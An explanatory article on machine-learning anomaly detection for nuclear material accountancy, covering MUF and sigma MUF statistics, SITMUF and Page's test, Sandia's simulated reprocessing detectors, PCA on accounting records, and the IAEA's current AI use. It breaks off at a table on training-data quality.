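# Machine-learning anomaly detection in nuclear material accountancy: data quality, bias and drift

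## How nuclear material is counted and when a shortfall becomes an alarm

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium, plutonium and thorium. A plant's operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand, and inspectors check whether the figures agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on accountancy for much of its safeguards work, which is the inspections and other measures it uses to verify that States keep nuclear material in peaceful use. It also uses seals, cameras and environmental samples to back up the accounts.

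Most safeguards are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 States in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan have narrower agreements that cover specified items, and the five nuclear-weapon States voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards.

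Since the late 2010s, researchers, many of them at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, have trained machine-learning models to detect unusual patterns in these accounts and in a plant's process readings. The alternatives are statistical tests that date from the 1980s and earlier. Judging the models requires some idea of where the data come from and how inaccurate they can be.

### From the plant's ledger to Vienna

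The operator keeps two sets of records. Accounting records hold the quantity of each material, its location and every change to it. Operating records hold the supporting evidence: calibration data for tanks and instruments, sampling results, and the operator's own estimates of measurement error. The State, or a regional authority acting for several States, uses the accounting records to prepare declarations, the formal reports it sends to the IAEA.

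The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes three accounting reports under the standard agreement. An inventory change report lists receipts, shipments and other changes batch by batch, and the State must submit it within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. A material balance report is due within 30 days of a physical inventory, when the operator establishes what is on hand. It compares the opening stock and the recorded changes with the closing stock. A physical inventory listing accompanies it and itemises every batch. Some operators also send the IAEA "mailbox" declarations, sometimes daily, with near-real-time data on receipts, material in process and shipments. These let inspectors arrive at short notice and know what they should find.

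Not every row in these reports contains a new measurement. Each batch has a measurement-basis code, which shows whether the batch was measured in the area now reporting it, measured in another area, or assigned an old value carried forward. Operators and States also correct earlier entries to fix mistakes or substitute better measurements, and each correction must identify the entry it amends. The account for a given month can therefore change after it is first reported, so anyone who trains a model on declarations has to decide which version to use.

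Inspectors compare the declarations with the plant's records and then measure some of the material themselves, usually a random sample. They accept the operator's values for the rest.

Nuclear material is counted within a material balance area, which is part of a plant, or sometimes a whole plant. Its boundaries are drawn so that the operator can measure every transfer across them and, when necessary, all the material inside. The time between two successive physical inventories is the material balance period. This is commonly a year, though large plants can also calculate interim balances much more often.

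### Items and bulk

Some forms of nuclear material are harder to account for than others. A reactor's fuel assemblies are separate, numbered items that the operator can count. In an area that holds only such items, the books should balance exactly, and any difference points to a problem, most often an accounting mistake.

Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel, handle acid solutions and powders. Plants that convert uranium or make fuel handle similar materials, and enrichment plants handle gas. A solution can't be counted item by item, so the operator measures its volume, takes a sample to determine the concentration, and multiplies the two. Some material also clings to pipes, filters and vessel walls, where it is hard to measure. At these plants the books almost never match the measurements exactly, and a plant that reported a difference of zero every time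 would be more puzzling than one that reported small differences.

The difference has a name, material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing inventory}$$

Suppose an area holds 100 kg of plutonium at the start of the period, receives 50 kg and ships 48 kg. According to the books, 102 kg should remain. The operator takes a physical inventory and finds 100.5 kg, so MUF is 100 + 50 − 48 − 100.5 = 1.5 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

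Whether 1.5 kg matters depends on sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give to MUF. If sigma MUF is 1 kg and nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero and exceeds 1.64 kg only 5% of the time. An inspector who is looking only for losses and accepts a 5% false alarm probability therefore sets the threshold at 1.64 kg. The MUF of 1.5 kg falls just below it, so there is no alarm. The result is not reassuring, because measurement error alone would produce a value that high in only about 7% of periods, but error remains a plausible explanation.

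The 5% false alarm probability is a convention in the research literature. The IAEA uses 1% as its example, which would raise the threshold in this case to about 2.33 kg.

### Where sigma MUF comes from

Safeguards statisticians usually assume that errors scale with the amount measured. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, use this multiplicative model, which in its usual form reads

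$$M_{i,t} = T_{i,t}\,(1 + S_i + R_{i,t})$$

where $T_{i,t}$ is the true amount at measurement point $i$ and time $t$, which nobody can observe, and $M_{i,t}$ is the reading. The random error $R_{i,t}$ takes a new value at every reading. The systematic error $S_i$ keeps the same value for a period, typically until the next calibration. Both have a mean of zero and follow normal distributions, with relative standard deviations $\delta_R$ and $\delta_S$.

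Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose ten batches of 5 kg are weighed on the same scale, with $\delta_R$ and $\delta_S$ both at 1%. The random errors are 0.05 kg each and partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.16 kg on the 50 kg total. The systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction and contributes 0.5 kg. Weighing each batch a hundred times would nearly eliminate the random error but leave the systematic error unchanged. To reduce the systematic error, the operator has to measure a standard of known value and correct the instrument, and even then an unknown residual bias remains.

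Sigma MUF combines the errors on all the terms of the balance. If $c_i$ is +1 for opening inventory and receipts and −1 for shipments and closing inventory, and $g$ runs over groups of measurements that share one systematic error, then

$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}}^2 = \sum_i \delta_{R,i}^2\,T_i^2 + \sum_g \delta_{S,g}^2\Big(\sum_{i \in g} c_i T_i\Big)^2$$

In the worked balance, independent errors of about 0.63% on each of the four amounts would produce the sigma MUF of 1 kg. If every instrument instead has a systematic error of 0.5%, the effect depends on how many instruments are used. With four separately calibrated instruments, one for each amount, the systematic errors contribute 0.79 kg to sigma MUF. With a single instrument and one calibration for all four, the contribution drops to less than 10 grams, because the error inflates both sides of the balance alike and nearly cancels. Real plants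 cannot use one instrument for everything, because a tank of solution, a can of powder and a drum of waste need different methods. Calculating sigma MUF therefore requires knowing how accurate each measurement is and which measurements share a calibration.

Sigma MUF covers only measurement error. The IAEA explicitly excludes mistakes, such as a wrongly transcribed weight, from its error variances, so a pair of swapped digits can put MUF many sigmas from zero even when every instrument is working correctly.

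Sigma MUF is itself an estimate, but the standard tests treat it as the true value. Suppose the inspector believes sigma MUF is 1 kg when it is really 1.5 kg. The 1.64 kg threshold then gives false alarms in about 14% of periods instead of 5%. If the inspector instead believes it is 1.5 kg when it is really 1 kg, the threshold rises to 2.46 kg and false alarms almost vanish. But a loss that the correct threshold would catch 95% of the time then raises an alarm only about 79% of the time. This is one reason the IAEA keeps its own statistics on how far operators' and inspectors' measurements of the same items have differed over many inspections.

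### How large a loss the balance can show

The IAEA plans its work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. These values allow for processing losses and are not critical masses.

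How good must the measurements be for a balance to reveal a loss of that size? Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, derive the answer for a common design goal, a 95% detection probability at a 5% false alarm probability. With no loss, MUF has a mean of zero, and a threshold of $h = 1.64\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ leaves 5% of the curve above it. A real loss of size $L$ slides the whole curve to the right, so that its centre sits at $L$, and does not change its width. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie above the threshold, the threshold must sit at least 1.64 sigmas below the new centre:

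$$L - 1.64\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}} \;\ge\; 1.64\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma_{\text{MUF}} \le \frac{L}{3.28}$$

For 8 kg of plutonium, that gives a sigma MUF of at most about 2.4 kg. Reducing the false alarm probability to 1% raises the divisor to 3.97 and lowers the limit to 2.0 kg. If the errors grow well beyond the limit, the two curves overlap more. The detection probability then falls towards the false alarm probability, as Shoman and colleagues point out, and an alarm eventually carries almost no information.

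An error of 2.4 kg is small compared with the amount of material a large plant moves. In *Use of Machine Learning with On-Line Monitoring Systems for Reprocessing* (2018), Cipiti and Shoman put the plutonium flow of a plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year at more than 10,000 kg annually. That is about 833 kg a month, and 2.4 kg is 0.29% of it. They conclude that a one-month balance needs measurement uncertainties below about 0.5%. This limit can be higher than 0.29% because it applies to the measurements that go into the balance, whose random errors partly average out, while 0.29% applies to the balance as a whole.

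The IAEA lists an expected uncertainty of 1% for closing a balance in plutonium reprocessing. For a month's flow, that would mean a sigma MUF of 8.3 kg, more than three times what the 8 kg goal allows. The IAEA's figures date from the 1970s and reflect what plants achieved then in normal operation, so they don't describe any particular modern plant. The difficulty varies widely by type of facility, with expected uncertainties of 0.2% for enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 4% for a scrap store and 25% for a waste store.

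To meet the goal, reprocessing plants have generally relied on destructive analysis, in which a laboratory dissolves and consumes a sample. The results are precise, but the analysis is slow and expensive. Much of the interest in machine-learning detectors comes from the hope that they could get as much information from cheaper sources, such as non-destructive assay (measuring material by its radiation or heat) and process monitoring data like tank levels, pressures and temperatures.

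### Many balances in a row

A yearly balance can also delay detection, since material that goes missing in January may not appear in the account until December. Plants with large flows can therefore close interim balances every month or more often, an approach called near-real-time accountancy. Each balance then covers less material and has a smaller absolute error.

Simply applying the 1.64-sigma test to each one does not work well, however. Twelve independent tests a year at 5% would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years with nothing missing. Each test would also ignore the others, so that a run of balances all slightly above zero would pass without comment. And the balances are not independent in any case, because each closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory. If the operator measures the inventory 0.5 kg too low at the end of March, March shows a false loss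 of 0.5 kg and April a false gain of the same amount. In symbols, when the inventory errors are independent of one another,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{MUF}_t, \text{MUF}_{t+1}) = -\operatorname{Var}(\text{inventory error at the end of period } t)$$

Systematic errors can shift successive balances in the same direction. For example, a flowmeter that reads slightly low on shipments makes every balance look a little short until somebody recalibrates it.

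The standard remedy, SITMUF (standardised independent transformed MUF), removes the part of each MUF that earlier balances predict. For each new balance, the analyst uses the previous ones and the known pattern of errors to calculate the MUF expected if nothing were missing, then subtracts it from the observed MUF to get a residual. Dividing the residual by its standard deviation puts every period on the same scale.

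Let $\mathbf{m}_{t-1}$ be the list of all earlier MUF values, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{t-1}$ their covariance matrix, and $\mathbf{c}_t$ the covariances between the new balance and the earlier ones. Then

$$e_t = \text{MUF}_t - \mathbf{c}_t^{T}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{t-1}^{-1}\mathbf{m}_{t-1}, \qquad s_t^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\text{MUF}_t) - \mathbf{c}_t^{T}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{t-1}^{-1}\mathbf{c}_t, \qquad \text{SITMUF}_t = \frac{e_t}{s_t}$$

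Shoman and Honnold also give a shortcut for computing the whole SITMUF sequence at once, which is to factor the full covariance matrix as $\boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^T$, with $\mathbf{L}$ lower-triangular (the Cholesky decomposition), and calculate $\mathbf{L}^{-1}\mathbf{m}$. If no material is lost and the covariance matrix is correct, the SITMUF values behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In a plant that runs steadily, the residual's standard deviation $s_t$ falls over the first few periods because a longer record gives a more accurate expectation.

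In the earlier example, MUF was 1.5 kg with a sigma of 1 kg, so the first SITMUF value is 1.5. Suppose neighbouring balances have a correlation of −0.4 and the next MUF is 1.0 kg, which is unremarkable on its own. The expected second MUF is −0.4 × 1.5 = −0.6 kg, because part of the first 1.5 kg probably came from measuring an inventory too low. The residual is therefore 1.6 kg, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.16} \approx 0.92$ kg. This gives a SITMUF of about 1.75, so the second balance is more surprising than the first even though its MUF is smaller.

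Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, then adds up small deviations in the same direction. In its usual one-sided form it keeps a running score:

$$P_t = \max(0,\; P_{t-1} + \text{SITMUF}_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } P_t > h$$

The allowance $k$ lets ordinary noise drain away, so that the score climbs only when values stay above $k$ on average. The floor at zero prevents a run of apparent gains from building up credit against a later loss. With $k = 0.5$, the values 1.5 and 1.75 take the score to 1.0 and then 2.25. A third value of 1.3, below 1.64 and so no alarm by itself, takes it to 3.05. If the analyst had set $h$ at 3, that would be the alarm. (These settings are only for illustration. In practice the analyst chooses $h$ to give a stated false alarm probability over the whole sequence.)

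Shoman and Honnold say that traditional accountancy relies heavily on Page's test on SITMUF, and they cite many studies in which it performs well against a wide range of loss patterns. They also acknowledge that there is no simple formula for the test's detection probability, like the 3.28 rule for a single balance, because the probability depends on the length of the sequence and the shape of the loss. It therefore has to be estimated by simulation.

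Page's test is powerful because the analyst knows beforehand that MUF should average zero if no material is lost, and how the measurement errors are correlated. Analysts calculate the covariance matrix from stated instrument uncertainties, since a plant rarely produces enough balances to estimate it from the data. This is an advantage only if the stated uncertainties are right. If the matrix leaves out a systematic error that persists from month to month, the test will add up that error as it would a real loss.

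### Three uses of the word "anomaly"

Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and safeguards inspectors all speak of anomalies, and they do not mean the same thing.

To a statistician, an anomaly is usually an outlier, a value unusually far from what the assumed distribution would produce, such as a MUF of 4 kg when sigma is 1 kg. The IAEA advises examining the circumstances before rejecting such a value, because somebody may have recorded it wrongly. It also warns that discarding unexplained outliers makes a process look less variable than it is. This warning is quite relevant to training data.

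In machine learning, "anomaly" means that a model's score for some stretch of data has crossed a limit its designers chose. The data may contain no outlier in the statistical sense, since a model may flag an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings. The flag may also have nothing to do with nuclear material; for example, a new pump could trigger it.

The IAEA uses "anomaly" as a formal category for serious problems. It covers "an unusual observable condition which might result from diversion of nuclear material" or from misuse of safeguarded items, as well as other problems that keep the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about a State. Several of the listed examples involve no statistics, such as refusing inspectors access, changing a facility's design without reporting it, or failing to follow agreed measurement standards. A significant inventory difference is also listed, so a significant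 MUF can be classed as an anomaly.

The IAEA uses the term "discrepancy" for an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between those records and the State's reports or the inspectors' observations. Many discrepancies have innocent causes. When one involves a significant inventory difference, the IAEA classes it as a possible anomaly and follows it up. The IAEA may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing only if nobody can explain the discrepancy.

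A flag from a learned detector comes well before any of this and is a reason for someone to look more closely. Even a formal anomaly is not a finding of diversion, because it is defined as something that might indicate diversion, and a plant can meet that definition through bad measurement practice alone.

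## How learned detectors work and where they are used

Relying on laboratory analysis can constrain a plant as well as cost money. *Monitoring Aqueous Reprocessing Systems for Detection of Facility Misuse*, by researchers at the University of Tennessee and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that limited inspection frequency can restrict the size and operation of a reprocessing plant. Shoman and Cipiti write in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Nuclear Safeguards* (2018) that the Rokkasho plant in Japan has an on-site laboratory because it produces so many samples and shipping them takes so long, and that the laboratory costs the IAEA a considerable amount to run. The IAEA has long wanted to do without such laboratories.

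Process monitoring and non-destructive assay are cheaper, and instruments can take both kinds of reading without an inspector present. Rokkasho monitors its solutions this way. But the IAEA has made limited use of these readings because many are too inaccurate for a material balance. Bulk mass measurements have an uncertainty of around 0.1% but do not show how much of the mass is plutonium. Gamma spectroscopy can estimate the plutonium content, but with an uncertainty of 5 to 10%. A 5% error on the 833 kg of plutonium that a large plant handles in a month would be about 42 kg, more than five significant quantities.

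Learned detectors check whether the gamma signal behaves as it normally does, without converting it into kilograms of plutonium. An instrument that measures absolute amounts poorly may still be consistent enough to reveal a change. The main technical question about these detectors is whether the instruments are consistent enough in practice.

### A plant made of software

The most fully described learned detector for accountancy was published by Shoman and colleagues in 2021. Data from working plants are expensive and rarely available, and they had none, so they used Sandia's Separation and Safeguards Performance Model. It simulates the movement of elements and isotopes through the vessels of a reprocessing plant, then adds random and systematic errors to the true values to simulate instrument measurements. The version they used represents a generic plant that runs PUREX, the standard solvent-based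 method of reprocessing.

Each dataset contained about 100 simulated operating years of 270 days (6,480 hours) each. The fuel entering the plant varied at random, so no two years were alike. This makes detection harder, as it would in a real plant, because the detector has to distinguish a loss from ordinary changes in the fuel.

At most measurement points the data covered five isotopes that a gamma detector could realistically observe in a PUREX plant: caesium-134, caesium-137, europium-154, americium-241 and plutonium-241. The researchers used the mass of each isotope, with measurement error added, instead of simulated gamma spectra, because calculating tens of thousands of spectra would have taken too much computing time. They acknowledged that this did not directly test the learned detector on gamma data.

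### From prediction to alarm

The detector has two stages. In the first, neural networks predict what the instruments should read if the plant is running normally. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training used data from normal operation and adjusted the weights to minimise the average squared difference between the predictions and the readings.

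The researchers first tried to train a single network on the whole plant, but it did not train well because some operations differed too much. They then divided the main processing area into three regions and trained a network for each.

The first region runs from the point where dissolved fuel enters the process to the columns that purify the plutonium solution. Material flows through it continuously, and what comes out depends on what went in earlier. The researchers used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward through a sequence. They gave it the previous 200 hours of input because that length produced the most accurate predictions.

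The second region is an evaporator, which collects solution up to a set level, removes water and releases a batch. The researchers matched each batch to the exact period in which its solution accumulated, and used a simpler network with no memory. A rolling 200-hour history doesn't suit the evaporator because, while it is filling, the network would be predicting the previous batch from solution that belongs to the next one.

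The third region is a buffer tank, where each new batch mixes with what remains of earlier ones. The researchers used another LSTM network for this region, but they had to supply the tank level and a running average of the tank's contents because the network could not make accurate predictions without them.

For each reading $x_t$ at hour $t$, the network gives a prediction $\hat{x}_t$, and the detector calculates the residual:

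$$r_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t$$

If material is lost, the residuals between the plant's measured behaviour and the network's predictions should grow. Unlike the expected MUF in a SITMUF calculation, the network's baseline for normal behaviour comes entirely from its training data.

No network predicts perfectly, so the residuals are never exactly zero, even in normal operation. The second stage must identify the unusual ones. The researchers chose an isolation forest over a fixed limit on each residual because they needed to consider several isotopes and three regions together.

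### Isolation forests and the 2% assumption

An isolation forest measures how easy it is to separate one data point from the rest. The algorithm picks a variable at random and splits the data in two at a random value between that variable's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every point is alone. An unusual point tends to be alone after only a few splits.

Suppose a set of residuals contains a thousand values spread between −1 and 1 and one value of 5. A first cut placed at random between −1 and 5 has a two-in-three chance of landing between 1 and 5, which isolates the 5. A value near zero needs many more cuts because it has close neighbours on both sides.

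One sequence of random cuts, called a tree, is unreliable, so the method averages over many trees. Liu, Ting and Zhou, who introduced the isolation forest in 2008, turned the average number of cuts $\bar{h}(x)$ into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points in each tree and $c(n)$ is the average number of cuts expected for that many points. Shoman and colleagues used 100 trees with up to 15,000 points each, and $c(15{,}000)$ is about 18.4. With trees of that size, a point that takes 18.4 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 scores about 0.83.

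The user sets the cut-off for the score through the contamination rate, which is the share of the training data assumed to be anomalous. Shoman and colleagues set it at 2%, although they knew that all their training data were normal. The forest therefore labels the most unusual 2% of normal hours as off-normal, mostly hours in which the simulated measurement errors happened to be large. If later data resemble the training data, the forest will label about 130 hours of a normal operating year as off-normal.

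One off-normal hour is therefore weak evidence of a loss, so the detector raises an alarm only when enough recent hours are off-normal, for example 10 of the last 15. The false alarm probability has to be estimated by running the detector on simulated years with no loss, because a calibration error persists from hour to hour and can make off-normal hours cluster. If each hour instead had an independent 2% chance of being off-normal, about three-quarters of 15-hour windows would contain no off-normal hours, and ten in one window would be practically impossible.

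Contamination rates from 1 to 6% also gave good detection. A higher rate often produced more false alarms without changing the detection probability, so the researchers had to adjust the alarm rule to match the rate.

The alarm rule has two settings, the length of the window and the number of off-normal hours required. Many combinations give the same 5% false alarm probability but differ in how well they detect losses. For most of the losses tested, the choice of settings made little difference, but for the most abrupt one it changed the detection probability by 23%.

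### The comparison with Page's test

Shoman and colleagues tested the detector on four loss scenarios of increasing difficulty and compared it with Page's test on SITMUF under nearly identical conditions. In the ideal case, the learned detector did better. That result depended on three assumptions:

- there was enough training data, which in the baseline meant 100 operating years;
- the alarm threshold was the best available;
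- the plant had no transients, meaning temporary disturbances with innocent causes.

The learned detector did worse than Page's test when each simulated sensor had its own systematic calibration error, as is usual in current plants.

The ideal case shows that the cheaper signals contain enough information to compete with a traditional balance, which was not obvious given their uncertainties. But it is closer to an upper limit on the detector's performance in a plant than to a forecast of it. Shoman and colleagues thought machine learning was unlikely to fully replace traditional safeguards in the near future, and expected it to complement them.

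Even with better detection, the two methods would not be interchangeable. MUF is a figure in kilograms that an inspector can trace back to individual measurements. The learned detector indicates that part of the plant is behaving unusually, and may help locate the problem because each region has its own residuals, but it does not give an amount of material. In 2018, Shoman and Cipiti noted that an earlier detector provided no transparent account of the material, and that this would have to be discussed with the IAEA.

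That earlier detector used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the normal data and treats whatever falls outside as off-normal. As with the isolation forest, the user must choose what share of normal data to leave out. If the share is 5%, about 5% of normal observations should fall outside the boundary, scattered at random, so a run of them would suggest a real change. The method does not account for the plant's cycles, such as tanks filling and emptying, so the researchers had to choose its inputs carefully. In *Unattended Monitoring and Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (2019), Shoman and Cipiti put an LSTM network before the support vector machine to predict the readings. The 2021 detector used the same arrangement, with the isolation forest in place of the support vector machine.

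### Looking for errors in the accounts

Detectors can examine the accounts as well as process readings. The accounts contain thousands of transactions, and a mistake in one can distort a balance, however good the instruments are. *Anomaly detection applied to a materials control and accounting database*, an older paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes checking such records as extremely tedious because the data are complex and diverse. An anomaly could mean an error, theft or diversion.

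Oak Ridge National Laboratory addressed the problem in *Machine Learning Approaches for Nuclear Material Accounting Data from Irradiation and Reprocessing*, a 2020 conference paper by Adams, Drescher and colleagues. Unlike the Sandia team, they had real data, consisting of transactions from a domestic nuclear material control and accountability system for material that was irradiated and then reprocessed. These are national records rather than State declarations to the IAEA, but the researchers also had international safeguards in mind.

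The records contain numbers, such as quantities, and categories, such as the type of transaction. The first step is to convert the categories to numbers, commonly by giving each one its own column of zeros and ones. The resulting table has many columns, and many of them overlap. For instance, if one type of transaction always involves the same kind of material, the columns for that transaction type and that material largely repeat each other.

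Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the overlap between columns. It finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation in the records, then the next such combination at right angles to the first, and so on. The first few of these combinations, called principal components, often capture most of the variation, and the analyst discards the rest.

The second step is cluster analysis, which groups records that lie close together in the reduced data. Adams and colleagues used it to describe what is typical for each main type of transaction. This matters because a value that is normal for one type may be unusual for another.

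The third step is a statistical test for outliers. If $\mathbf{x}$ is a record, centred and scaled, and the columns of $\mathbf{P}$ are the principal components the analyst has kept, then $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^T\mathbf{x}$ is the closest approximation to the record that those components allow. The Q-residual is the squared size of what is left over:

$$Q = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^T\mathbf{x} \rVert^2$$

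Suppose two columns normally rise and fall together, so that the first component gives them equal weight. A record with values of 2 and 2, in standard deviations from the mean, fits the pattern exactly and has a Q of zero. For a record with values of 2 and −1, the closest approximation is 0.5 and 0.5, which leaves differences of 1.5 and −1.5 and gives a Q of 4.5. The combination is unusual, but neither value is extreme, so checking each column separately would probably miss it.

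Adams and colleagues tried the test on records they had deliberately corrupted by rearranging the data, and measured how much Q increased. They report in their abstract that the leading components capture typical behaviour well enough to support anomaly detection, but they give no detection or false alarm probability. They also introduced the errors themselves, and real clerical errors may look different. The experiment is best read as a demonstration on real records that the method is feasible.

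A transaction record reflects both what happened to the material and how the accounting system recorded it, so a change in paperwork could look like a change in the process. To separate the two, the researchers also arranged the data as a graph in which each inventory item is a point and each transaction is a link between points. They could then follow an item through irradiation and reprocessing instead of treating every transaction as an isolated row. They used graph neural networks to summarise the structure and adapted the PCA outlier tests to it.

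Shoman and colleagues describe an earlier project, the Multi-Isotope Process Monitor, that applied PCA and Q-residuals to gamma spectra from reprocessing. They consider it limited because PCA can capture only linear relationships, which is one reason to use neural networks instead. But a neural network has many more weights to fit and generally needs more data.

### Learning with and without examples of losses

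The Sandia and Oak Ridge detectors are unsupervised, meaning they were trained without labelled examples of what they were meant to detect. Supervised detectors learn from data labelled "normal" or "loss" to tell the two apart. The first stage of the Sandia detector is technically supervised, because the network learns to predict a known reading. But none of its training examples is a loss, so it is unsupervised as a loss detector.

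An unsupervised detector works only if its training data represent normal operation and a loss of material makes the data look different from that baseline. The second condition can fail even when the first holds, because difference from the baseline is only a proxy for missing material. The detector may respond strongly to a harmless change in operation and weakly to a real loss.

A supervised detector avoids this mismatch because it is trained directly to find losses. Shoman and colleagues suggest that it could perform better on known types of loss with serious consequences, because it could learn which features of the data matter for them. However, this approach relies on the labelled losses resembling later ones. Labelled examples of real losses are scarce, so researchers have to simulate losses and decide which ones to include.

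Shoman and Cipiti argued in 2018 that safeguards must use unsupervised methods because a supervised one would need examples of every possible kind of misuse. That seems too strong, since a supervised detector can sometimes recognise losses similar to those in its training data and could be used alongside an unsupervised one. By 2021, Shoman and colleagues were describing supervised learning as potentially useful, and a companion project led by Gladen was using a few examples of loss to try to improve anomaly detection in general.

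Page's test also needs no examples of losses, so Shoman and colleagues regard it as a fair benchmark for an unsupervised detector. But the test is designed to detect a rise in MUF specifically, whereas an unsupervised detector includes no assumption about what a loss looks like unless its designers add one.

### Recent work on reactors

*Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* (2024), from Idaho National Laboratory, later applied an isolation forest to a digital twin of the AGN-201, a small, low-power reactor used for teaching and research. A digital twin is a computer model of real equipment that uses live data to stay synchronized with it.

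The researchers ran a simulated exercise in which a red team made deliberate disturbances and a blue team tried to detect them. The isolation forest found six significant anomalies it had not encountered before, all related to changes in reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. It ran alongside detectors based on reactor physics, and the researchers present it as a supplement to them rather than a replacement.

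The reported accuracy in identifying operational deviations is 99%, but accuracy is hard to interpret when anomalies are rare. If 1% of readings were abnormal, a detector that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate. Detection and false alarm probabilities would be more useful, although six anomalies are too few to estimate the detection probability with much precision.

The study is also only loosely related to material accountancy. An unexplained change in how a reactor runs may interest inspectors, but it is not a measurement of how much material is present. The same limitation applies to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles of the SAFARI-1 Research Reactor* (2026), which looks for anomalies in neutron measurements from inside a South African reactor. Both papers show continued interest in unsupervised detectors and use information from real reactors,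 but neither tests whether a detector can find a shortfall of material in a plant that handles solutions and powders.

### What inspectors use in late 2026

The IAEA already uses machine learning, but mainly on evidence other than nuclear material accounts. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA's summary of a January 2025 workshop, reports gains in finding and prioritising relevant open-source information and in reviewing surveillance footage. It does not list accountancy among the current uses. It also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

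Reviewing surveillance video is probably the most advanced of these applications. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026), and people have to review the footage. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. It combines an existing vision model with a small classifier that learns to detect a particular object or activity. The inspector labels some images, and the software extends those labels to similar images and selects others that would be useful to label.

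The team included staff from the IAEA and the European Commission, which runs the Euratom inspectorate, and tested the software at the inspectorates. No learned detector for accountancy appears to have been tested at an inspectorate. One reason may be that video is much easier to check. A reviewer can see whether a flagged image shows a container being moved, but can't tell by looking at a residual whether plutonium is missing.

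Satellite images and open-source text help the IAEA judge whether a State's declarations are complete, for example by revealing construction that the State has not reported, while accountancy tests whether the declared quantities are correct. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, and Xinhua reports more than 2,800 for 2025.

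Parada and colleagues identify satellite image processing and knowledge management as two of the more achievable near-term uses of machine learning in safeguards. The IAEA has a system that continuously collects text from the web for analysts to review, and it has prototyped models that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Parada and colleagues also say AI could help analyse State declarations and reports, but they present this as a possibility, not as current IAEA practice.

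The IAEA's plans suggest that its wider use of AI is still at an early stage. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), published in January, lists 17 capabilities that most need outside support. One is the ability to provide advanced analytical tools, including machine learning. A new initiative called SGAi will identify uses for AI in safeguards and put it into operation. Another, SGLake, will bring together data from different sources on a single secure platform. That platform would help a detector that combined declarations with process readings, but the plan does not include a decision to build such a detector.

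The IAEA's Symposium on International Safeguards, held every four years, took place in Vienna from 9 to 12 November 2026. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026), issued in February, listed among its topics the deployment of AI and machine learning and the oversight of AI tools for as long as they are in use. Because it lists themes rather than individual papers, it does not show that anyone presented a working detector for accountancy.

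Early news coverage doesn't provide such evidence either. Xinhua's report on the opening mentions closer cooperation with industry, training and new inspection equipment, but no learned detectors. WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator presented its work on the digital transformation of material accounting and control systems. Digital records are easier to analyse, but digitising an account doesn't mean that machine learning is used to check it. As of November 2026, there is no public sign that the IAEA or Euratom routinely uses a learned detector on declarations or material balances, and the detectors described here are still at the research stage.

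## Poor, scarce and simulated training data

An inspectorate would need data to train one of these detectors, whereas an analyst can set up Page's test from stated instrument uncertainties before the plant closes its first balance. A learned detector takes its baseline from the plant's operating records, so faults in those records become part of the baseline. Such records are also scarce, which is why most published experiments use simulated ones.

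Data can be good or bad in several ways, and a dataset that passes on one count may fail on another.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recorded values are close to the true ones | A clerk enters grams where the form expects kilograms |
| Completeness | No record is missing | A shipment has left, but its report is late |
| Consistency | Records of the same event agree | Shipper and receiver give one batch different names |
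| Provenance | The source of each value, and every later change to it, is on file | Nobody can tell whether a weight is new or carried forward |
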